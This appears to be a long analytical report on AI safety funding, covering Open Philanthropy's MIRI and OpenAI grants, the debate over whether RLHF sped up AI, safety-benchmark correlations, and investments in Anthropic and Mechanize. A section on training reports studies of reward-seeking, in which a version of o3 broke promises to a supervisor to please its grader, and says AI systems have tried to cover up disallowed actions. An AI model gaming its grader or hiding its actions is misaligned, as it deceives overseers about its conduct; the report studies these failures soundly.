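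According to Open Philanthropy, in 2019 the committee recommended $2,652,500 over two years, on top of what remained of the 2017 grant. That figure includes an increase made in November. In 2020 the committee recommended $7,703,750, the largest of the four grants, which totalled about $14.6 million. On both the 2019 and 2020 pages, Open Philanthropy briefly explained that it saw the basic arguments for and against much as before, and that the committee's combined judgements had set the amount.

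Open Philanthropy therefore published much less of its reasoning as the grants grew. Anyone can read and dispute its 2016 reasoning for granting $500,000, but for a grant 15 times as large, the public record contains only an average of the committee members' figures. That average may not be an amount that any member thought was right. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this weakness, warning that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had gone deeper than they had. It discontinued the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its grantmaking teams.

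### MIRI's later verdict

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) reported that a major research effort, the non-public work MIRI had begun in 2017, had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of how they carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. Because the research began after the 2016 review, its failure does not vindicate the reviewers. It is better evidence about the larger, later grants than about the papers they had read, and a funder making risky bets should expect some of them to fail.

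In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In June MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team was leaving to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI still called some of the team's work "stellar".

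This fits the advisers' strongest judgement quite well. They had said that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). In late 2023, a poll of most of MIRI's researchers found a median forecast of nine years until human-level general AI, and deep learning was by then the obvious route. MIRI gave up on the research for much the same reason the advisers had given for doubting it. A funder who shared the advisers' expectations about AI in 2016 could have concluded that the research was unlikely to help without settling whether the mathematics was any good.

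Open Philanthropy's other conclusions get less support. It had compared Agent Foundations unfavourably with research closer to machine learning, but MIRI thinks that most of that research avoids the central difficulties too. Bourgon writes that the whole field, including MIRI, has made little progress relative to what is needed. That judgement covers the work the advisers preferred, so MIRI can be pessimistic about its own research without agreeing that the alternatives were better.

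It also settles at most one of the two disagreements that Soares identified in 2016. Soares had hoped that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first. The advisers look right to have doubted this, since the leading systems came from deep learning and owe little to Agent Foundations. The other disagreement was about whether anyone can make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. MIRI still thinks this is extremely unlikely. If MIRI is right, the problem that Agent Foundations addressed was real, and the researchers ran out of time to solve it.

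Some people at MIRI still rate the work highly. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a commenter asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded and whether their goals were valuable. An employee, giving a personal opinion, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This answer shows that the team influenced other researchers, which has some value, but not whether its ideas have made any AI system safer.

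The 2016 argument that MIRI might again do good in ways nobody could foresee has held up better, though perhaps not in a way Open Philanthropy would have chosen. Bourgon reports that Yudkowsky's 2023 article for *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and that policymakers and the public took the danger of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Speaking out is now MIRI's main activity, although Open Philanthropy had listed its outspokenness as a risk. A grantmaker who favours an international halt could consider this the best result of the $14.6 million, while one who thinks the campaign discredits AI safety would consider it harmful.

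## Training models on human feedback: a safety technique that may have sped up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) clearly matters to real AI systems, whereas Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's theorems ever would. Safety researchers, including two of those advisers, developed RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, and it became a standard way to train chatbots. People in AI safety still disagree about whether developing it did more good than harm, because it made language models easier to sell as well as better behaved.

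A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. In RLHF, people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. This lets people teach a model things they can recognise but could not define, such as tact or a good summary.

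In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why safety researchers wanted the technique. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it towards actions they judged highly. The alternative was something like writing down human values as a formula. He expected simple versions of the technique to run into trouble, since consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could gain by misbehaving. But before 2017 most researchers took little interest in these deeper problems, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. Christiano wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start addressing its flaws.

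### Christiano's defence

Christiano says the main benefit of the technique was what researchers learned from it. They can argue for years about how training on human approval will eventually fail, but they learn more by building such a system and studying it. Warnings about speculative failures also persuade few people until someone has fixed the ordinary ones. Much of the earlier alignment theory was needed only if learning from people would take impossibly many human judgements, so it was useful to find out whether it did.

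More ambitious proposals use the same parts as RLHF. Debate, for instance, needs a way to train models on a judge's verdicts. Christiano also thinks that people learn from practice which complicated plans can work. Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated, but Christiano thinks some of them are hardly more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters.

The main objection to the work is that it made AI more useful and profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano answers that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because developers could get nearly as far by training models to imitate examples of good answers. As RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it without caring about safety. Safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI and aren't trying to speed it up, so he expects their accidental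 contribution to be small. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

Christiano also thinks that delay is worth less than it appears. His reason, known as the overhang argument, is that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and spending would have jumped more abruptly once they noticed. A commenter objected that it would be better still if everyone then decided not to rush. Christiano adds that losing a week mattered little in 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risk. But if powerful AI arrives a week sooner, the lost week is arguably one near the end, when many more people are at work and when Christiano himself expects most useful safety work to happen.

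Other critics worry that RLHF hides problems, because a model trained on approval learns to avoid what looks bad, and some bad behavior looks fine. Christiano agrees that this is a danger but notes that researchers can still train models without RLHF to see which problems it hides. He doubts that companies without RLHF would have looked for a deeper fix, because cruder ones were available. Some people would rather train models to imitate human text, hoping that the models will stay close to what humans do. Christiano suspects that imitation is no safer than RLHF at the same level of usefulness, but he is unsure and wants experiments.

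The most damaging criticism, if true, is that the approach cannot work for very capable systems, because most of its benefits would then be imaginary. Christiano, who defends the technique, thinks the existing arguments that such training will produce a deceptive system despite simple precautions can support a probability of 50% but not 90%. That is a large concession, and a funder who fully agreed with him could still be alarmed.

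### How much ChatGPT owed to it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote the best-known comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and the older GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT advanced AI development as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. A few days later the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, faster than any consumer app its analysts could recall, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

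He also doubted that the technique was inevitable. Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had its own RLHF system, and it employed many of the same people. Before ChatGPT, he recalled, defenders of RLHF had told him that the work might well not happen without them. If others would have done it anyway, both the benefits and the harms of doing it are smaller. Another commenter concluded that RLHF research was either neutral or harmful. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped, that doing things sooner matters a great deal in science, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the overall effect negative.

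Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought that training it to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect. As evidence he cited two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning against a reward model. Side-by-side comparisons suggested that the newer model was only modestly better. But other commenters noted that the two may also have differed in their underlying data. The older model had learned from human ratings too, so the comparison may understate what human feedback contributed, even if it accurately reflects the effect of reinforcement learning.

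In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka called it "economically unviable" and, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, took this as evidence that RLHF was what made chatbots sellable. Someone replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Neither knew how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter suggested, perhaps more usefully, that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but still do a lot to prevent terrible ones, which are what stop a company from releasing a product.

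Their numbers turned out to be closer than their rhetoric. Habryka was counting all AI spending in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2–5% of the total, and Christiano was happy to accept that. Christiano had earlier complained that, if every important event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later pointed out a flaw in that complaint. The variances of independent causes add up, so a hundred events that each move investment by $10 billion would together produce a typical swing of

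$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

billion dollars, and not the trillion that adding them directly would give.

Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, human-level general AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at powerful AI than most investment, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He credited reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF brought human-level general AI at least four to eight weeks closer.

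### A week can reverse the verdict

The two sides have to estimate the same four quantities, and they differ on all of them.

| Quantity | Christiano | Habryka and other critics |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner the technique came | Somewhat; others would have developed it once it mattered commercially | Perhaps much sooner; no independent lab had it |
| How much that sped up AI | A few days, including his work on early language models | At least four to eight weeks |
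| What a lost month costs | Little, because spending would have caught up later | More, because extra competitors also make regulation harder |
| What the technique taught | The basis for debate and similar methods | Little, if the approach fails for very capable systems |

Let $m$ be the number of months by which safety researchers brought the technique forward, and let $s$ be the number of months by which each of those brought dangerous AI forward. Let $k$ be the harm from each month lost and $L$ the value of what researchers learned by having the technique early. The value of the work is then

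$$V = L - k\,m\,s$$

In this example with invented numbers, the technique came 12 months sooner, and each of those months brought dangerous AI forward by $s$ = 0.05 months, so the world lost 0.6 months, or about 18 days. If losing a month does 100 units of harm and the lessons were worth 70 units, the work's net value is 70 − 60 = +10. If $s$ is 0.07 instead and everything else stays the same, the loss is 0.84 months, or about 26 days, and the net value is 70 − 84 = −14.

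Here, a shift of about a week in the arrival date of a technology that does not yet exist is enough to change whether a project is good or harmful. Christiano and Habryka differ by more than a week. Even if they agreed on how much RLHF sped up AI, they could still disagree about $L$ or $k$, and therefore about whether the project was good or harmful.

Christiano admits a mistake that lowers $L$. He expected debate and related methods to start working with fairly small language models, and was wrong by about a factor of 100. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well even on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. In his favour, his team was working on RLHF before it had much commercial value, so researchers may have gained years of experience while chatbots arrived only slightly sooner.

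### Sorting research into alignment and capabilities

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that research doesn't divide neatly into "alignment research" and "capabilities research". That makes it hard for a funder who gives up on such calculations to simply back the first and avoid the second. Ngo sees alignment and capability as primarily properties of AI systems. Capability is how able a model is, and alignment is whether it pursues what people want. The effects of research depend on what others later do with it. Darwin's studies of barnacles and finches led him to principles governing all life, and Ngo expects big advances in understanding neural networks to be just as widely useful.

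Even researchers who could foresee the effects would disagree about which were good. Those who think alignment is very hard tend to consider most existing work useless or harmful, while Christiano defends RLHF. Ngo thinks most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and will not generalise far.

Ngo suggests looking for two features in research. The first is attention to a model's worst behaviour, which may be rare and may appear only when the model predicts that it won't be detected. The second is an attempt to understand the model's internal reasoning, whereas most researchers study only its behaviour. Basic RLHF does badly on both because it rewards answers that people like, however the model arrived at them. Some of the later work Christiano wants does better on the first, because it addresses failures too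 rare or too damaging to train on directly.

One commenter replied that it is simpler to define alignment research by its purpose, as whatever people do mainly to make AI aligned. Ngo answered that some people sincerely build frontier models to study alignment, and that a funder who judged by motive would reward applicants for professing the right beliefs. The commenter agreed that grantmakers should judge whether a proposal looks useful, whatever its author's motives, but that leaves grantmakers guessing at effects again. Ngo's features are easier to see in a proposal than its effects are, though they don't show whether the work would do more good than harm, because a better account of how models think could also help people build stronger ones.

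The same exchange shows that the labels are little help in judging individuals. Ngo thinks that Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability and another of Open Philanthropy's advisers on MIRI, has done more for alignment than almost anyone. Another commenter considered Olah's work almost irrelevant to alignment.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such arguments with measurement. They tested whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capabilities score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounted for about 71% of that variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capabilities score.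 A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Every safety benchmark was scored so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
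| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. MT-Bench, the benchmark in the table closest to what RLHF trains for, ranks models much as a capability test would. That gives Habryka some support, because it suggests that the models people prefer are mostly the more capable ones. It could also mean that the developers of the best models had spent the most on human feedback, but Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 64.2% even among base models, which had not yet had chat training.

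The method compares different models, but a funder usually wants to know what a technique does to a given model. A technique could make one model much safer and no more capable, and these correlations would not show it. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can avoid this problem by holding the model fixed, but expect developers to stop doing so once a score becomes popular. Their 40% cut-off for a "low" correlation is a judgement call, and a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. They also left out areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency and hidden backdoors.

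They advise safety researchers to work on problems that persist or worsen as models grow, because a safety property that improves whenever companies build bigger models will probably improve without a grant. They also warn that researchers applying to grantmakers have a reason to present capabilities work as safety work.

Later results suggest caution with all such correlations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one, the model reads records of an agent's actions and picks out the unsafe ones. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among twenty. Using the average of accuracy on harmless and unsafe records instead gave a correlation of 0.71. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64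 among seven models, but this apparent trade-off vanished among eighteen.

Ren and colleagues had a somewhat larger sample, but the choice of metric mattered for them as well. One measure of language models' calibration, or how well their confidence matches how often they are right, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had a 20.1% correlation. So it may be impossible to say whether calibration improves automatically with capability without specifying the measure.

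Some risks also appear to grow with capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and notes preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Part of this may come from how safety is defined. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it could help someone design a weapon.

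### Whether the training makes models safe

The value of what researchers learned from RLHF depends partly on whether this kind of training can keep working. It has worked fairly well on current models, in combination with methods that developers have added to it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses great worry about future ones.

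Some failures are easy to spot. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up answering every prompt with a description of a wedding party. A model that has learned what its grader will reward, and aims at that, is much harder to notice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that shares its developers' goals.

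To separate the two, they trained copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs, using thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and 9% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points.

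This is indirect evidence about RLHF, because OpenAI was training these versions for capability and had given them no safety training, and the grader in the invented documents was an automated code checker. But RLHF also trains a model against a grader, and a reward model's score for a good answer doesn't show why the model gave it. Højmark and colleagues also warn that further training may just teach a reward-seeking model what each test rewards.

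Both sides of the RLHF dispute can cite the result, because it is the kind of realistic failure that Christiano hoped people could study and that his critics feared the training would produce. It probably deserves little weight in judging the 2017 work, because companies would have used reinforcement learning to teach models to code anyway, and researchers would have encountered the problem there.

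Anthropic has found limits in alignment training more broadly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Developers may be able to make alignment training generalise better. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that it does so when they first teach a model the content of the document setting out how it should behave.

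Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most encouraging recent result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise further training to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on tests that the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger, with little loss of capability. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This counts against the view that training can only hide bad behaviour from the test being used. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure, whereas Christiano expected RLHF to fail where people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one.

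## Backing AI companies and their founders: OpenAI, Anthropic and Mechanize

People who put safety money into AI companies often defend it by arguing that somebody else would soon have done the same, as Christiano did with RLHF. They need the argument more than he did, because they are backing companies whose products many safety researchers fear. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Two of the field's largest donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up launched in 2025 to automate all work, came from a research group funded largely by safety grants, though no safety funder chose to back Mechanize itself.

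### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit that mostly worked on advancing AI. It had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something larger. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it thought best. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares. The grant was 60 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI the year before.

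Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought AI safety would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so rather than bet on one line of research, it preferred a close relationship with a leading laboratory, which might be useful in many situations.

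This reasoning required Open Philanthropy to judge people rather than the quality of particular research, the question that had caused so much trouble with MIRI. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky probably knew more about some of OpenAI's staff than any outside reviewer could have learned, but he was badly placed to be sceptical of them.

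The published case for the grant does not discuss whether the money might speed up AI. Open Philanthropy did plan to base renewal on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was tangibly helping it become one. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025), but little public evidence yet shows what he changed there. Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later wrote that he was unsure what he could legally share. He said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes.

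### Whether the $30 million mattered

Moskovitz reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky about what would have happened without the grant. He concluded that OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding sooner or received more from its other donors. He put the chance that it would never have got going at "effectively 0%", and hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI down.

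A critic replied that OpenAI could have existed without the grant and still progressed more slowly. The critic compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result that excites investors. For a laboratory with no other money, $30 million buys a

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$$

chance of at least one such result. But a laboratory that can already afford 300 draws has a 95% chance, and 30 more add only about one percentage point. So the effect of the grant depends on how much other money OpenAI could have obtained. Moskovitz pointed out that its original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, which helps his case only if they would have paid when asked. He also thought the urn was a bad analogy. As a director of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had seen investors put money in because they liked the story and some smaller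 milestones. In 2018 OpenAI announced that it was broadening its base of funders, but by then it had already had a year of Open Philanthropy's support.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy got its board seat in return for lending social backing to OpenAI's claim to be a safety project, rather than for its money. By Hoffman's count, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI exceeded all its other AI safety grants combined. Moskovitz's more ordinary explanation is that young organisations routinely give seats to major backers. He remembered Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, as happy for Open Philanthropy to join and untroubled if it declined. Both accounts may be true, since an organisation can offer a seat casually and still benefit considerably from the reputation of the person who takes it.

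The name may even have mattered more than the money. One defender of the grant called it quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, because it gave safety-minded people influence over OpenAI for a modest sum. The same defender estimated that safety-minded people had brought powerful AI six months to three years closer by going to work there. The grant was not responsible for most of those careers, but if it encouraged even a small share of them, the effect could outweigh anything $30 million bought. In the same discussion, someone thought that speeding up AI by 0.1% would do more harm than a 5% increase in OpenAI's attention to safety would do good, but was unsure enough that a decent argument could have changed their mind.

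On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He also thought OpenAI had set important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

That November, after Karnofsky had left, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The next day, one commenter still thought it was a good bet to have safety-minded people with influence there, but worried that Altman might return and remove them from the board. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not enforce its decision once staff and investors took his side. A funder buying a board seat in 2017 would have had to estimate in advance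 how weak that power was, and Open Philanthropy did not address this in its published reasons.

### Investing in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, invested in its first round, as did Moskovitz. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

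Explaining his decision in an online exchange in 2025, Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thought prominent AI founders had no trouble raising money. If he had declined, he thought, Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start, as several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did, and might even have got a better price for its shares. His giving grows with his wealth, and he expects it to be needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best. He did not think the world would be "obviously better" if he had declined, though he allowed that the difference might not have appeared yet.

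His argument about the proceeds is a sort of hedge that works only if he can sell in time. Tallinn agreed that it works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. The money also has to reach safety work. FTX had backed efforts to reduce AI risk too, but it collapsed. Fortune reports that its Anthropic stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying its customers. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. That makes the profit more likely to go to charity, though not necessarily to AI safety.

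Tallinn's critics mostly objected to the signal that investing sends. One argued that people reasonably see an investment as an endorsement of the company's existence, and that the investor then finds it socially harder to criticise the company in public. Without well-known safety donors behind it, Anthropic might have had more trouble recruiting people who worried about AI. The critic thought the safety community should have coordinated to prevent another such company from starting, but admitted that this would have alienated the founders and lost the community its influence over them. Tallinn considered it plausible that "aligned" investors had helped with early recruiting, but wasn't sure. He thought the founders had mainly wanted to keep venture capitalists' desire for profit from influencing their early strategy.

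Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in work he thought would increase the risk, or become biased in its favour. Tallinn said the worry about signalling had made him hesitate too, and he had discussed the investment with Soares and Yudkowsky around that time.

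Later philanthropic investors had the same concern. All the investors interviewed in ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI table* accepted that their reputations could lend Anthropic undeserved credit if it failed to live up to its values, and all were prepared to sell their stakes. Selling would withdraw their endorsement, but Anthropic would keep the money it had already raised, and someone else would own the shares.

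Moskovitz, who attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer, sounds less settled than Tallinn. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, from October 2025, he described a constant tension over whether creating new capabilities means creating dangerous ones, even in direct safety research such as interpretability. He did not feel "super resolved on" this.

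### Why investors seldom ask about harm

Tallinn's critic also suggested that he publish his concerns about a start-up before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining could read them. Tallinn answered that he could not remember ever worrying that a start-up outside AI would do more harm than good.

An ordinary investor assumes that a company's success would be good and only tries to estimate how likely it is. If the product succeeds, the investor and the customers both benefit, and if it fails, the investor loses the stake but the rest of the world is little worse off. But with an AI company that might build something dangerous, the danger comes from success. A better team, more money and faster growth would all raise the value of the shares, but could also increase the harm.

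Tallinn thinks this is the main reason venture capitalists tend to dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe. They assume so strongly that start-ups are good that they don't treat AI as an exception. Admitting that they don't know whether an investment will do good or harm also makes it harder for them to raise money. He recalled an event in San Francisco where leading technology executives talked about wanting to create "lots of externalities", as though side effects could only be good. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, the judges regularly argue about whether a project would do harm.

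If Tallinn is right, fear of catastrophe would not have put others off, so his claim that they would have paid is more believable. A safety donor would also learn very little about whether a company is good for the world from seeing that experienced investors want to buy it.

### Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Besiroglu had co-founded it, and Open Philanthropy provided most of its funding. In April 2025 the three announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". An AI agent attempts a realistic office task in one of these simulations and learns from its grade. The founders expected automation to bring vast abundance and wanted it as soon as possible.

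The Arab Times reported that Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also makes grants, praised the founders' earlier work but was "sad to see this". He expected automating most labour to be a huge loss for most people. Others in AI safety were angrier, and a prominent effective altruist called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". Critics thought the founders had taken money meant to make AI safer and used what they learned to speed up AI development.

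Barnett replied that Mechanize had separate funding and would not meaningfully use the tests, data or tools he had worked on before, and that he knew of no grant to him with a condition about slowing AI. He thought it absurd that an employee should owe permanent loyalty to the views of a former employer's donors. One commenter agreed that the duty wasn't permanent but proposed a temporary one. If a lawyer spent several years learning the trade at an environmental charity and then went straight to a timber company, the charity's supporters would feel cheated even though the lawyer had broken no contract.

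The charge of misusing grants looks weak on the public evidence. At its launch, Epoch said its mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI would be developed, and it delivered forecasts and data that people with opposing views relied on. Jaime Sevilla, its director, said he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that on balance he supported faster development. He wrote that he would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, though he did not think anyone faced that choice. Many safety funders would gladly accept such a delay. A funder and a grantee could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether speeding up AI is good, because they disagree about how bad delay would be.

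Funders cannot easily prevent such a split. One commenter suggested that they ask more about an organisation's outlook as well as its proposal. But a forecasting group that hires only people who are worried about AI will produce forecasts that nobody else trusts, and groups will not hire sceptics if every departure looks like a betrayal. Shorter grants would let a funder stop funding an organisation whose views change, but they also make staff insecure and give the funder more power over what they conclude. In early 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, and another commenter wondered whether it should offer to return unspent money if its views had shifted in the meantime.

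Mechanize would probably have had enough capital even if funders had withheld grants. Its investors include Patrick Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to Welcome to the Jungle. Grants may have helped the founders build their expertise and reputation, which investors could not supply so easily. Another investor in Mechanize said that economically useful AI worried him far less than attempts to build a "data centre full of geniuses". A critic replied that nobody could automate the whole economy cheaply without also hastening the arrival of superhuman AI researchers.

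### "It would have happened anyway"

Money is the easiest contribution to replace, because one investor's dollars buy the same computers as another's. A reputation or a vote on the board is harder to replace. Let $N$ be the net effect on the world of a company getting the money, and $c$ the chance that someone else would have provided it on similar terms. Let $G$ be the good that only this backer would do, by giving away the profits or voting differently on the board, and let $S$ be the harm from the backer's endorsement and later silence. Then the value of backing the company is

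$$V = (1-c)\,N + G - S$$

Suppose a company is harmful, with $N = -100$, and that $G = 12$ and $S = 4$. If the chance of a replacement is 95%, the investment is worth −5 + 12 − 4 = +3. At 90%, it is worth −10 + 12 − 4 = −2. So a donor can do good by investing in a harmful company, but only if they are very sure that others would have invested otherwise. $G$ must exceed $S$ even if a replacement is certain, so the critics' point about endorsement still applies if Tallinn is right about venture capital.

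The argument that others would invest anyway is weaker for a group than for one person. Each safety-minded investor may be right about the others, but if they had all refused, the company would have had a harder start. Tallinn accepted this as a fair criticism of his investment, if he thinks of his choice as a policy shared by people like him. Dai, whose refusal had prompted the remark, doubted that human decisions are linked closely enough for that reasoning to apply. He said he had relied on ordinary ethics and game theory.

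Mechanize's founders extended the argument to all technology in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They note that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. They consider nuclear power a poor counterexample because it has good substitutes, and human cloning a weak one because its benefits would take too long to arrive. They conclude that, because full automation is coming, the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

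Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that this claim cannot be refuted, because its defenders can dismiss any technology that people failed to develop as not useful enough. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport, and governments subsidised renewable energy for decades before it could compete. Drago also asks why anyone would need to recruit engineers to bring about the inevitable. This objection is slightly off target, since Barnett and colleagues claim only that the outcome is fixed and allow that people can delay it. But many safety researchers want that delay. Barnett and colleagues say the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They treat this gap of about two years as short, but Christiano and Habryka were arguing about a few weeks.

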